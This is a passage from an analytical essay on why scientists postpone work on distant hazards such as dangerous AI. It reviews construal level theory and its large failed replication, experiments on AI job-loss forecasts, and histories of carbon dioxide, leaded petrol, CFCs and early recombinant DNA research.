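Construal level theory covers only step 2, and it leaves open whether abstract thinking raises or lowers concern. Concrete details can be frightening, so a hazard might be easier to ignore without them. But abstract thinking is also supposed to draw attention to why an action is worth taking, and preventing a catastrophe is a strong reason to act. If so, distance should make safety work more attractive.

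Studies of how psychological distance affects moral judgement have produced conflicting results. In 2008, Tal Eyal, Liberman and Trope reported that people judged wrongdoing more harshly, and good deeds more favourably, when the acts were distant. Han Gong and Douglas Medin then found the opposite. The psychologists Iris Žeželj and Biljana Jokić tried to resolve the conflict with four larger studies, reported in *Replication of Experiments Evaluating Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment* (2014), and found no systematic effect of distance in time.

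The argument works better if the hazard and the work are at different distances. Dangerous AI may be thirty years away, but a project to prevent it could start on Monday. A researcher would think about the benefit in general terms and about the obstacles in detail, such as the lack of established methods and the difficulty of finding a supervisor. If the project were due to start in ten years, the researcher would think about the obstacles in general terms too. The researcher might therefore favour doing safety work in the future but be reluctant to do any now.

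*The effect of level of construal on the temporal distance of activity* (Liberman, Trope and colleagues, 2007) reports four studies that varied how abstractly people thought about an activity. People who thought about why someone would do the activity chose a later date as appropriate for it than people who thought about how someone would do it. If this applies to research, someone who thinks of AI safety only as a worthy goal may feel that the work should be done later, whatever their timeline.

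Robin Hanson, the economist who made the case for waiting, popularised a broader version of the theory on his blog, *Overcoming Bias*. He distinguished a "near" mode of thought, which deals with details and practical constraints, from a "far" mode, which deals with ideals and broad categories. He suggested that people use far mode partly to make a good impression, because opinions about remote matters have few consequences for the person who holds them, and that near mode guides more of what people do. If so, a researcher could sincerely say that safety matters but choose projects for quite different reasons.

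Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, has used Hanson's terms to help explain how machine-learning researchers behave. In his account, they think about their current models in near mode and about the dangers of much more capable AI in far mode, so they seldom connect the two.

However, people may think abstractly about a future technology simply because nobody knows the details. An engineer can describe how today's software fails, but not how a machine that nobody has designed will fail. Hanson's own advice to wait for a fairly concrete design amounts to waiting until near-mode thinking is possible. A researcher who talks about future AI only in generalities may therefore have good reasons to accept premise 2 of the case for waiting, that the dangerous system will differ from today's. To show that distance itself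 causes abstract thinking, an experiment has to vary the distance while keeping people's knowledge the same.

### A replication in 27 countries and regions

Psychologists had published hundreds of experiments on construal level theory by the time Calderon and colleagues tested its central claim. They collected usable data from 11,775 people at 78 laboratories in 27 countries and regions between July 2023 and October 2024. Their study was a registered report, so the journal reviewed the plan before they gathered the data. Participants were about 22 on average, and most laboratories gave them course credit.

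The team screened 106 earlier experiments for ones to repeat. They left out any that other researchers had failed to replicate, and this exclusion, if anything, favoured the theory. They chose Liberman and Trope's experiment on time and a 2006 experiment by Kentaro Fujita and colleagues on space. They found no suitable originals for the other two distances, so they adapted these two designs.

Each participant took part in one of the four experiments. A positive d in this table means people thought more abstractly about the distant version, as the theory predicts.

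| Distance | What participants imagined | Original d | New d | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Doing everyday activities tomorrow or next year | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.003 to 0.16 |
| Space | Moving to a home nearby or near a distant city | 0.55 | 0.04 | −0.03 to 0.11 |
| Social | A similar or dissimilar person doing the activities | None | −0.27 | −0.34 to −0.19 |
| Likelihood | Helping a friend who had a 95% or 5% chance of moving house | None | 0.03 | −0.05 to 0.11 |

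Only the effect of time was in the predicted direction and distinguishable from zero, and it was tiny. People chose abstract descriptions for an average of 9.41 of 19 activities when they imagined next year and 9.09 when they imagined tomorrow. A random person from the "next year" group would choose more abstract descriptions than one from the "tomorrow" group about 52% of the time, compared with 74% in the original study. The effect was clear for five of the activities and clearly reversed for five others.

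A flaw in the questionnaire produced the social result, which had seemed to contradict the theory outright. The abstract descriptions tend to be more flattering. "Showing friendliness", for example, sounds nicer than "saying hello". A 24-year-old British woman might have been asked to imagine Hannah, who was 26 and had a lot in common with her, or Paul, who was 44 and had little. People tended to choose the more flattering descriptions for the person who resembled them. When Calderon and colleagues adjusted for this, the social effect fell to 0.006 and the effect of time rose slightly, to 0.12.

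The original experiments were small, which helps explain why their results were so much larger. With 32 people in two equal groups, a result normally reaches statistical significance only if d is above about 0.72. An experiment that small will therefore either miss a true effect of 0.08 or greatly exaggerate it, and journals have tended to publish the significant results. An experiment would need 4,927 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect the size of the new estimate for time, while the typical earlier experiment had 70.

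Courtney Soderberg and colleagues combined the published experiments in a 2015 meta-analysis and found that psychological distance had a medium-sized effect on how abstractly people think. But when Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same data in 2024 with methods that correct for selective publication, their estimate was close to zero.

### Objections to the replication

The theory's defenders blame the way Calderon and colleagues ran the experiments. *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a commentary in the same journal, objects that many participants were inattentive and that some were not tested in their native language. It also faults the translations and describes the instructions meant to create distance as confusing, weak or mixed up with how positive the descriptions were. The defenders reanalysed some of the data and ran a new replication, and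 both times they found an effect of distance in time.

Calderon and colleagues report that 21.5% of participants in the experiment on time could not correctly identify the date they had been asked to imagine. Excluding these participants left the estimate at 0.08, but the confidence interval then just included zero. The team also found no sign that results depended on country, on which of 15 languages people used, or on whether they took part online.

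The complaint about weak instructions is harder to dismiss. Calderon and colleagues checked that people regarded next year as much more distant than tomorrow (d = 0.98), but they asked people who had been in one of the other three experiments, and they first explained what "temporally distant" meant. This shows that people understand the difference when asked about it, but not that those filling in the main questionnaire felt next year was far away. However, laboratories where people rated the difference as greater did not find larger effects on abstraction.

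An earlier experiment suggests that more involving instructions may produce a larger effect. In *Does temporal distance influence abstraction?* (2021), Sánchez, Coleman and Ledgerwood asked students at one Californian university to select the date one day or one year ahead, then spend a minute imagining their lives at that time. They excluded anyone who chose the wrong date or later forgot which one they had been given. Among the remaining 485 students, those who imagined life in a year chose 13.88 abstract descriptions out of 25 on average, compared with 12.60 among those who imagined tomorrow. The effect size was 0.276, more than three times Calderon and colleagues' estimate but less than a third of the original.

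Sánchez and her co-authors specified their analysis in advance, which makes their result more trustworthy than most in this literature. But it is still one study, and not every larger experiment has found the same result. Their table of earlier work includes an unpublished experiment by Yoav Bar-Anan with 897 people, the largest in the table, in which those who imagined the more distant time chose *fewer* abstract descriptions (an effect of −0.18).

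The problem does not seem to lie only in the 2026 materials, because other replications have also failed. The *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory*, presented at the 2025 conference of the Society for the Improvement of Psychological Science, repeated 20 randomly selected published studies, each with 2.5 times as many people as the original, for a total of 6,513. Nineteen failed to replicate. The average correlation was below 0.10, which corresponds to a d of about 0.2 at most.

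*Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological Theories*, another commentary on Calderon and colleagues, raises a different kind of objection, about what a failed replication should mean for a theory. It raises some doubts about design and measurement but does not declare construal level theory a success or a failure. It discusses how psychologists should revise theories as evidence accumulates, and recommends more open and reusable records of what each theory claims and which findings bear on it. Such records could help with construal level theory, which is so broad that almost no single result could refute all of it. Calderon and colleagues similarly ask for the theory to specify the conditions under which its effects reliably appear.

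The size of the effect matters more for explaining delay than whether it is exactly zero. Even if the effect size is 0.276, moving an event from tomorrow to next year makes only a small difference to how abstractly people think about it. A gap of thirty years might make a larger difference, or next year may already feel remote enough to produce most of the effect. These experiments can't show which is true, because none asked people to imagine anything decades away.

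Calderon and colleagues also left part of the theory untested. They did not study the shift from feasibility to desirability, or whether abstract thinking leads people to choose a later date for acting. Those effects could exist even if distance has little influence on answers to the questionnaire. But the theory's explanation for them is that distance makes people think abstractly, so without that link they would need another explanation.

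### Bringing climate change closer

In 2016 the psychologists Adrian Brügger, Thomas Morton and Suraje Dessai reported experiments in which they led people to think about climate change as either near or distant. Making it feel near did not reliably make people more willing to act. Campaigners had long hoped it would, for instance if people heard about floods in their own region instead of melting ice in the Arctic. But it did change what people's willingness depended on. Their response depended more on how much they feared climate change when they had nearby effects in mind, and more on how sceptical they were about it when they had distant effects in mind.

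If AI researchers reason in the same way, their views on safety work would depend mainly on whether they believed the arguments for the danger when advanced AI seemed decades off. Fear would matter more once it seemed close. Shorter timelines would then change which researchers were more concerned without necessarily raising average concern, and a survey that reported only the average could miss the change. This is speculative, because the climate experiments were small compared with the 2026 replication and studied how members of the public respond to a hazard that scientists already understand fairly well.

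### Telling people that AI will arrive sooner

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran a similar experiment on AI. In *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), published in *The Journal of Politics*, they randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to replace human workers in many occupations, each with a different predicted date (2026, 2030 or 2060). The fourth group read no forecast. All participants then answered questions about automation, their worries about losing work, and policies such as retraining and a universal basic income.

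People who read a forecast with an earlier date were generally no more worried about job loss than those who read one with a later date, and no more likely to support a basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Menon and Zhang also combined the three groups that had read a forecast and compared them with the group that had read none. The forecast readers were more concerned about technological unemployment, but their policy preferences were no different.

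UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), a press release from Menon's university, reports that when the groups are considered separately, only people given the 2060 forecast worried significantly more about losing jobs than those given no forecast. It suggests that 2060 may have seemed more credible. The survey took place in March 2024, so people in the 2026 group were asked to believe that machines would replace teachers, nurses and software engineers within about two years. The press release also says that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, which is hard to reconcile with the 2060 result or with the article's abstract.

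This result seems to count against the idea that people neglect hazards because they are far off. If that were the main reason, concern should have risen as the date came closer. With about 610 people in each group, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.16 between two groups. It would probably have detected an effect the size of the one Sánchez and her co-authors found, but it could easily have missed one as small as 0.08.

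But according to the press release, the forecasts did not meaningfully change participants' estimates of when automation would reach their own jobs or other people's. The experiment may therefore show that a short text is a poor way to change people's timelines, rather than that changed timelines have no effect. An AI researcher who shortens a forecast after using a much better model has probably changed their mind more thoroughly than someone who read a few paragraphs in a survey.

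Losing a job is also easier to picture than an AI system escaping human control. Many people have been unemployed or know someone who has, so they can imagine it concretely whether it happens in 2026 or 2060. And survey participants give up nothing by agreeing that the government should pay for retraining, whereas a scientist who takes up safety research has to give up some other project.

### Whether the theory applies to experts

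None of the participants in these experiments were experts on the hazard in question. Expertise could weaken the effect of distance, because someone who builds AI systems knows many specific ways they fail and may find it easy to imagine similar failures in 2060. But expertise could also strengthen the effect, because the same researcher thinks about today's systems in such detail that future ones may seem vague and unserious by comparison, which is roughly what Bensinger's account suggests. Experiments with students can't show which of these is true.

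The experiments make it hard to assume that AI researchers put off safety work because distance made them think about the danger abstractly. These researchers did expect danger in the distant future, speak about it abstractly and do little. But the distant date may have contributed very little to the abstraction, which the lack of a known design could explain just as well. The theory would have better support if people had begun to think about the hazard more concretely once forecasts shortened, and had acted as a result.

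Hanson's observation that people hold high-minded opinions about remote matters but act on practical concerns is somewhat easier to defend, because it doesn't require distance to change how abstractly people think. Praising safety work may simply be easier than doing it. If so, incentives explain the delay, and the distinction between near and far modes adds little.

A result from the preparations for the 2026 replication may be more useful. Before choosing the Behavior Identification Form, Calderon and colleagues tested whether scores on it changed when they directly asked people to imagine events in concrete or abstract terms. The scores did change, and the effect (d = 1.42) was almost eighteen times that of changing the date from tomorrow to next year. How abstractly people think can evidently change a great deal, but changing the date has little effect on it.

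A laboratory that suspects its researchers neglect safety because the problem feels vague could therefore ask them to write out the first month of a safety project, without trying to change their view of when the technology will arrive. If they can write the plan and then want to begin, vagueness was probably holding them back. If competent people try hard and cannot name a useful first task, that is some evidence for premise 3, that work done now would not carry over to the dangerous system. If they write a good plan but return to their old projects, the laboratory would do better to look at what it rewards.

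## Three cases from chemistry

The histories of carbon dioxide, leaded petrol and the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators and spray cans show how scientists and companies responded to real hazards. In each case it helps to ask what the experts knew, how far off they thought the harm was, who gained from waiting, what changed people's minds and what damage the delay caused. If distance in time were the main cause of delay, we would expect people to have acted fastest on lead, which was already poisoning workers, and slowest on carbon dioxide.

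### Carbon dioxide

In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius published the first calculation of how much the Earth would warm or cool if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air changed. Scientists already knew that the gas traps heat. Arrhenius did the calculation because he was trying to explain the ice ages.

No laboratory could then measure how much of the Earth's heat a whole column of air absorbs. As Crawford explains in *Arrhenius' 1896 Model of the Greenhouse Effect in Context* (1997), Arrhenius used an American astronomer's measurements of heat from the full moon. When the moon is low, its rays cross more air, so he could compare measurements taken at different angles to estimate how much heat carbon dioxide and water vapour absorb. He then worked out the temperature change for each latitude band in each season. He also allowed for the extra water vapour that warmer air holds,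 which traps more heat. The work took him about a year.

Svante Arrhenius's paper, *On the Influence of Carbonic Acid in the Air* (1896), estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the Earth by about 5–6°C. The best modern estimate is about 3°C. The paper also included a calculation by the geologist Arvid Högbom that burning a year's coal, about 500 million tons, added roughly a thousandth to the carbon dioxide in the air. Högbom thought the weathering of rocks removed about as much.

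In a popular lecture that February, Arrhenius estimated how long coal alone would take to warm the planet. He reckoned that the oceans would absorb five-sixths of the gas, so the amount in the air would rise by one six-thousandth a year, or by half in 3,000 years. The American Institute of Physics' *The Carbon Dioxide Greenhouse Effect* (2026) states that he expected the amount to double in 3,000 years. A rise of half fits his numbers better, and also fits the 3–4°C of warming that Crawford reports from the lecture.

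Arrhenius welcomed the prospect of a warmer climate and said his distant descendants would "live under a warmer sky". Walther Nernst, another leading chemist, imagined setting fire to useless coal seams to warm the climate.

By 1904 the world was burning about 900 million tons of coal a year, and Arrhenius moved his forecast earlier. In a popular book published in English in 1908, he wrote that industry might noticeably change the amount of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere within a few centuries. He also lowered his estimate of the warming from doubled carbon dioxide to 4°C, and still looked forward to a better climate and larger harvests.

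Arrhenius's first estimate, that carbon dioxide would take 3,000 years to rise by half, depended on coal use staying at its 1896 level. At the 1904 level, the rise would have taken 2,100 years. If coal use had grown by 3% a year from then on, it would have taken about 140. Carbon dioxide reached one and a half times its pre-industrial level in the 2020s. Arrhenius was right about the mechanism, but his first estimate was about twenty times too long.

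This is the clearest of the three cases in which a long timeline removed concern. According to the American Institute of Physics, hardly any of the few scientists who studied the physics of climate thought it worth speculating about "an unimaginably distant future". But Arrhenius was not strictly postponing anything, because he did not think warming was a hazard. He remained just as cheerful when his forecast shrank from thousands of years to hundreds. The slow pace may be part of why he was unworried, since farmers can adapt to a change more easily over thirty centuries than over one.

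Most other scientists ignored Arrhenius's idea because they thought it was wrong. In 1900 the Swedish physicist Knut Ångström reported that removing a third of the carbon dioxide from a tube hardly changed how much heat the gas absorbed. He concluded that the gas already in the air absorbed nearly all the heat it could, so adding more would make little difference. He wrongly treated the atmosphere as a single slab. Heat escapes to space from its thin upper layers, and extra carbon dioxide there makes it escape from higher up, where the air is colder and radiates less. Arrhenius published a reply, but other scientists seem not to have noticed or understood it. They also believed the oceans and plants would absorb any extra carbon dioxide.

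Guy Stewart Callendar, an English steam engineer who studied the weather in his spare time, revived the theory before the Second World War. In *The artificial production of carbon dioxide and its influence on temperature* (1938), he estimated that people had added 150,000 million tons of carbon dioxide to the air in fifty years and that about three-quarters of it was still there. He calculated that this was warming the world by 0.003°C a year, a rate at which 1°C of warming would take more than 300 years.

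Archer and Pierrehumbert point out in *The Sky is Rising!* (2011) that Callendar assumed constant emissions, which made the future rise look much too slow. He too thought a little warming would do no harm. The World Economic Forum's *The Callendar effect* (2022) quotes his hope that burning carbon might hold off "the return of the deadly glaciers".

Callendar's critics had good reasons for doubt. He had left out important physics, such as the way rising air carries heat. They also doubted that carbon dioxide was rising, and thought only careful measurements over several decades could settle the question. Later research showed that most of the warming Callendar had found was natural.

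That was a reason to begin measuring at once. Monitoring had a long lead time, and it didn't require anyone to know what harm the gas might do. It may well have been feasible. Archer and Pierrehumbert note that the readings Callendar used from about 1900 and 1935 were very close to later measurements of air trapped in ice. Premise 3 of the case for waiting, that early work would not carry over, was therefore false for monitoring. Yet Weart, in *The Discovery of the Risk of Global Warming*, judges that scientists learned almost nothing of value about global warming for more than half a century after 1896.

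In 1957 the oceanographer Roger Revelle and the chemist Hans Suess used radioactive carbon to estimate how quickly the sea takes up carbon dioxide. They found that a typical molecule passes from the air into the sea within about ten years, which seemed to support the view that the sea would absorb the extra gas. But Revelle also realised that the chemistry of seawater limits how much extra gas it can hold. He and Suess wrote that the rise was still small but might become significant within decades if fuel use kept growing exponentially. The expected date had moved closer partly because they no longer assumed constant emissions. The following year Charles David Keeling began measuring carbon dioxide on Mauna Loa in Hawaii, and within a few years he could show that it was rising.

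Before 1957 nobody seriously proposed burning less coal, so no industry had much reason to fight the theory. Everyone who used cheap fuel gained from waiting, whether or not they had heard of the theory. The harm from the delay up to then is hard to estimate. People released most of the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels later, when scientists understood the danger much better, so delay since then has probably done more damage.

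### Leaded petrol

In the early 1920s General Motors (GM) wanted to compete with Ford by selling cars with more powerful engines, but these engines suffered from "knock", which happens when fuel ignites too soon. Thomas Midgley, who worked under GM's head of research, Charles Kettering, found that a little tetraethyl lead in the petrol prevented knock. In 1924 GM, DuPont and Standard Oil set up the Ethyl Corporation to make the additive, and deliberately left the word "lead" out of its name.

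In *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, Needleman and Gee tell the story as one of industry resisting good evidence. Herbert Needleman was involved in the later part of it, because the industry attacked him for studying how lead affects children's intelligence. But many of the early warnings survive in letters and in the published proceedings of a government conference.

Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. In 1922 the chemist Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably collect near the ground on busy roads. When the Surgeon General asked GM whether it had considered public health, Midgley replied that it had given the question "very serious consideration" but had no experimental data. He was still confident that the average street would contain too little lead to detect.

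In October 1924 five workers at a Standard Oil laboratory in New Jersey died of lead poisoning, some after violent hallucinations, and another 35 fell seriously ill. At least six more had died at other sites. New York banned the sale of leaded petrol, and in May 1925 the Surgeon General invited manufacturers and public-health experts to a conference in Washington.

Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, told the conference that poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be "in nearly universal use" before the public and the government noticed. Alice Hamilton, the country's leading authority on lead, said that a factory might control its workers' exposure but nobody could control exposure across the whole country. Emery Hayhurst of the Ohio health department countered that leaded petrol had been on sale for 27 months, and some cases should have appeared by then if it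 were dangerous.

The two sides disagreed about whether the harm existed and how long it would take to appear. Needleman and Gee report no one arguing that action could wait because the danger lay in the future, and people had been breathing the lead since the first day of sales. Distance in time therefore cannot explain the delay. At most, the slow build-up of lead in the body made it easier to deny the harm.

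Hayhurst's position suggests that incentives played a part. A week before the conference, he wrote to the Public Health Service that he could "quite agree" with a colleague who wanted to stop the public using lead, but feared that human progress could not continue under such restrictions. He was also a paid consultant to the Ethyl Corporation, which few people knew. His letter shows that he took the hazard more seriously in private than his public statements suggested, but it doesn't prove that the money influenced him, since he gave another reason.

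### Kehoe's rule

Robert Kehoe, a toxicologist, spoke first for the industry and argued that there was no evidence of danger to the public. He said the companies would give up leaded petrol if anyone could show that it caused actual harm, but they shouldn't have to abandon something so useful on the basis of opinions. Later critics called this the Kehoe paradigm, or "show me the data". Several of the public-health experts wanted instead to keep the product off the market until its makers had shown that it was safe.

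A rule that strictly demands proof of safety could keep out almost any new chemical, because nobody can prove the complete absence of harm. Kehoe's rule lets a dangerous product stay on sale while researchers look for evidence, and it works only if competent people are looking and are free to report what they find.

After the conference the Ethyl Corporation suspended sales while a committee of scientists investigated. In seven months the committee studied 252 people, including drivers, garage workers and factory workers, and found "no good grounds" for a ban if proper regulations controlled the petrol's distribution and use. But it warned that longer exposure might produce chronic disease and that the research "must not be allowed to lapse". It urged the Public Health Service to ask Congress for money for long-term studies.

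The Service never carried out the studies. For about forty years, the Ethyl Corporation and GM paid for all the research on the additive, much of which Kehoe directed. This was postponement in the strict sense, because a government committee had accepted that the hazard might be serious and had said what work was needed. No new forecast made that work less urgent. Sales resumed, and the companies funding the research stood to lose money if it showed that the additive was harmful.

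Kehoe's studies were also seriously flawed because they had no unexposed comparison group. To find out whether lead was harmful, he compared workers who handled the additive with others at the same plant, whom he treated as unexposed. The second group also had lead in their bodies, so he concluded that lead was natural and harmless at ordinary levels. When critics objected that the whole plant was contaminated, he went to a farming village outside Mexico City and found lead there too. Because the groups he compared had all absorbed lead, the differences between them understated its harm.

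By 1954, Kehoe was describing the health hazards of leaded petrol as worth investigating but "hypothetical in character", according to a quotation reproduced by the Oxford Lead Symposium. His own research made it easier to see the hazards as hypothetical.

Clair Patterson, a geochemist who had used lead measurements to work out the age of the Earth, challenged Kehoe's view. He had to keep modern lead out of his samples to get accurate measurements, and in doing so he realised how much of it there was. He and his colleagues compared modern people with ancient remains and estimated that the human body now contained about 600 times as much lead as before industrialisation. In 1965 he argued that the lead levels Kehoe called normal were only typical. He later said that the Ethyl Corporation had offered to fund him in return for helpful results. After he refused, the Public Health Service did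 not renew its contract with him and the American Petroleum Institute ended its own.

Patterson changed the scientific argument, but lead was removed from petrol partly because it ruins the platinum in catalytic converters. In 1970 GM, which had sold its share of Ethyl eight years earlier, announced that it would fit converters to meet new air-pollution rules. The US government ordered a gradual reduction in leaded petrol in 1973, defended the order in court against Ethyl and DuPont, and completed the phase-out in 1995. In Germany, concern about dying forests led the government to favour converters, and so to support unleaded petrol across Europe. As the incentive explanation predicts, behaviour changed when the rules and rewards changed.

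Cost also mattered. Midgley had praised alcohol as an anti-knock fuel in 1921, but he estimated that making it from farm waste would cost two dollars a gallon. By April 1925 he and Kettering were saying that tetraethyl lead was the only material available. In US Navy tests in 1933, petrol with 20% alcohol performed almost exactly as well as leaded petrol, so a practical alternative existed, even if it would have cost more or earned its makers less.

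The average American child had 13.7 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood in 1976 and 2.0 in 2000. Researchers have since found damage to children's intelligence below 10 micrograms, and no level that is clearly safe. Needleman and Gee cite one estimate that the fall in lead, by raising children's intelligence, brought an economic benefit of $100–300 billion for each year's births in the United States. Removing lead from petrol caused only part of the fall, because manufacturers were also removing it from paint and food cans. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for road vehicles, stopped in July 2021, 96 years after the Washington conference.

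### CFCs and the ozone layer

Midgley's next major discovery was meant to make refrigerators safer. In the 1920s they used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison people if they leaked. In 1928 he and his colleagues found that a CFC worked as a coolant and was neither poisonous nor flammable. Two years later he demonstrated this to the American Chemical Society by inhaling the gas and using it to blow out a candle.

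CFCs hardly react with anything, which made them safe to breathe but also makes them last a very long time in the air. The British chemist James Lovelock had invented a detector sensitive enough to find them at a few dozen parts per trillion, and in 1971 and 1972 he measured them on a voyage from Britain to Antarctica and back. He and two co-authors reported the results in *Nature* in January 1973 and wrote that the presence of the gases posed "no conceivable hazard".

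Lovelock later explained that he had meant there was no conceivable toxic hazard. He was right that CFCs would not poison anyone at those concentrations. His reassurance was mistaken because he had not considered the harm they could do high in the atmosphere. The remark had nothing to do with how far off the harm might be. But his measurements were very useful, because they suggested that nearly all the CFC-11 ever produced was still in the air. They prompted Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, to ask what would eventually happen to it.

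Mario Molina and Rowland published their answer in *Nature* in June 1974. CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms. Each chlorine atom then takes part in a cycle:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The first reaction destroys a molecule of ozone (O₃), the gas that shields life from most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. The second frees the chlorine to start again, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Molina and Rowland estimated that CFCs would stay in the atmosphere for 40 to 150 years. Most of the damage was therefore decades away, but it would continue for decades after production stopped, so waiting for clear damage before acting would lead to much more of it.

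The manufacturers replied that the theory was unproven. In 1975 DuPont, the largest producer, promised in newspaper advertisements to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by depleting ozone. This resembled Kehoe's rule, but publicly funded independent scientists were already looking for the evidence. Many Americans stopped buying spray cans that used CFCs, and in 1978 the United States banned most of them, before anyone had detected any loss of ozone due to CFCs.

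Over the next few years the case for further action seemed to weaken. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences forecast that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16% of the ozone layer, but by 1984 it had lowered its estimate to 2–4%. DuPont had meanwhile cut back its search for substitutes. A fair-minded person could have thought it sensible to wait for better science, and a company that wanted to keep selling CFCs could make the same argument.

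In May 1985 three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin, reported that the ozone above their station each October had fallen by more than a third. No model had predicted this, and models had been predicting smaller losses of ozone while this much larger one was already under way. They left out reactions on the surfaces of cloud particles in the very cold air over the pole, which turn chlorine into forms that destroy ozone when sunlight returns in spring.

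Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had firmly established the cause of the ozone hole. It required countries to halve their production of the main CFCs by the end of the century and provided for regular reviews of the evidence. At later meetings, governments tightened it to a complete phase-out, which took effect in richer countries in 1996. The agreement was easy to correct, as David Collingridge recommended decisions should be when a technology's harms are hard to foresee. DuPont announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. By then it expected international controls that would also apply to its competitors, and it had the resources to develop replacements.

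Later studies have modelled what would have happened without the treaty. In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues assumed that CFC production would have grown by 3% a year, and found that two-thirds of the ozone layer would have disappeared by 2065. In 2021 Paul Young and his colleagues estimated that unregulated CFCs would have added about 2.5°C to global warming by the end of this century. Most of this would have come from the CFCs, which trap heat, and the rest from damaged plants absorbing less carbon dioxide.

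These studies compare the treaty with never acting, so they overstate its effect if governments would have acted later anyway. They also don't measure the harm done by the thirteen-year delay between Molina and Rowland's paper and the treaty. That harm includes a larger and longer-lasting ozone hole, which scientists expect to persist until about the 2060s.

Distance in time does not easily explain how quickly each response came. The United States restricted CFCs four years after the first clear warning, when the expected harm was mostly decades away. It took about fifty years to begin reducing lead in petrol, although the lead was reaching people immediately. Spray cans were easy to replace, whereas the whole car industry designed its engines around leaded petrol. Independent scientists could also study CFCs from the start. Three cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered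 more, but both seem more important than when the harm would occur.

### Choosing cases by outcome

All three hazards turned out to be real, which is why historians write about them. Suppose that experts issue a hundred warnings, governments ignore them all, and ten prove correct. Histories of those ten would make ignoring warnings look like a terrible policy, even though it did no harm in the other ninety cases. It might still have been a bad policy, if the ten disasters cost more than a hundred precautions would have, but nobody could work that out from the ten histories alone.

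The European Environment Agency's two *Late lessons from early warnings* reports cover hazards such as asbestos, lead and CFCs. The first, from 2001, examined whether people could have acted on early warnings sooner and at lower cost. It observed that the costs of prevention are usually tangible and often short-term, while the costs of doing nothing are less tangible and usually come later. That gives both a present-biased person and an industry with immediate profits a reason to delay. But the 2013 sequel, which contains Needleman and Gee's account of leaded petrol, acknowledges that the first volume left out false alarms, and it tried to make up for this with a chapter on them.

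In that chapter, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner say that most of the cases in the two volumes are "false negatives", meaning hazards that people did nothing to prevent despite warnings. They draw on *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007), for which Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner searched the policy literature and interviewed experts to find cases that people had described as regulation of a trivial or non-existent risk. Only four of the 88 cases they found met their definition of a false alarm. One was the American campaign to vaccinate the public against swine flu in 1976, when the epidemic that officials feared never came.

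Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomed the attempt to count false alarms but rejected the result. He found the criteria questionable and objected that Hansen and his colleagues had labelled many highly uncertain risks as "real". When a risk remains uncertain after years of study, precaution looks better if the risk is counted as real and worse if it is counted as a false alarm. Leaving such cases out would be more cautious, but might leave too few to conclude much.

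The 88 cases were ones that somebody had already called false alarms, so even if the classification was right, four out of 88 doesn't measure how often warnings are wrong. It mainly shows that critics of regulation often chose disputable examples. The figure also leaves out warnings that everyone ignored and then forgot, because those never led to any regulation. To estimate how often warnings are right, someone would need to list them before their outcomes were known and check them decades later.

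Successful precautions create a bias in the other direction. If governments had banned all CFCs in 1974, the ozone hole might never have appeared, and critics could now call Molina and Rowland's theory an expensive scare. The precautions that geneticists adopted at the Asilomar conference in 1975 are similarly difficult to judge, since the accidents they feared did not happen.

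## Three cases from genetics

In the 1970s geneticists halted some of their own experiments before anyone had been hurt, whereas the makers of leaded petrol kept selling it while they waited for proof of harm. But the accidents the geneticists feared could have happened within months, and they set aside other dangers, including the alteration of human genes. In 2024 biologists warned against making mirror-image bacteria at least ten years before they thought anyone could build them.

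### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing one of the first experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different organisms. He hoped to use SV40, a monkey virus, to carry a bacterial gene into animal cells. His student Janet Mertz wondered whether the virus's DNA would also multiply inside *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters. It had also contaminated some batches of polio vaccine, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), a history by a former director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH).

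Mertz described the plan that June during a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist who taught there, phoned Berg and objected to putting the virus's genes into "a bug that grows in your gut". He later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition", because laboratories might already be handling something that caused cancer in people. Mertz feared that success could be a step towards eugenics, according to the history magazine Distillations.

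Pollack's call annoyed Berg, but he asked other scientists what they thought and eventually put the experiment on hold. His laboratory made a hybrid of SV40 and *E. coli* DNA in 1972 but never put it into bacteria, as Katja Grace (2015) recounts in *The Asilomar Conference*, a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Few laboratories could make such molecules at the time, so the hazards still seemed "a distant possibility", in the words of Asimov's *The Biorisk Question*, an article on a biotechnology company's blog. Then Mertz found that the enzyme EcoRI made it easy to join DNA from different sources.

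In June 1973 the biochemist Herbert Boyer told a conference of specialists about a simple method for joining any two kinds of DNA. The specialists voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks. The conference chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, wrote that the new molecules "may prove hazardous to laboratory workers and to the public", as quoted in Invention & Technology's *The DNA Dilemma*. The academy asked Berg to lead a committee. According to Time's *Doomsday*, other scientists were by then planning the same kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up, and were asking colleagues for the materials.

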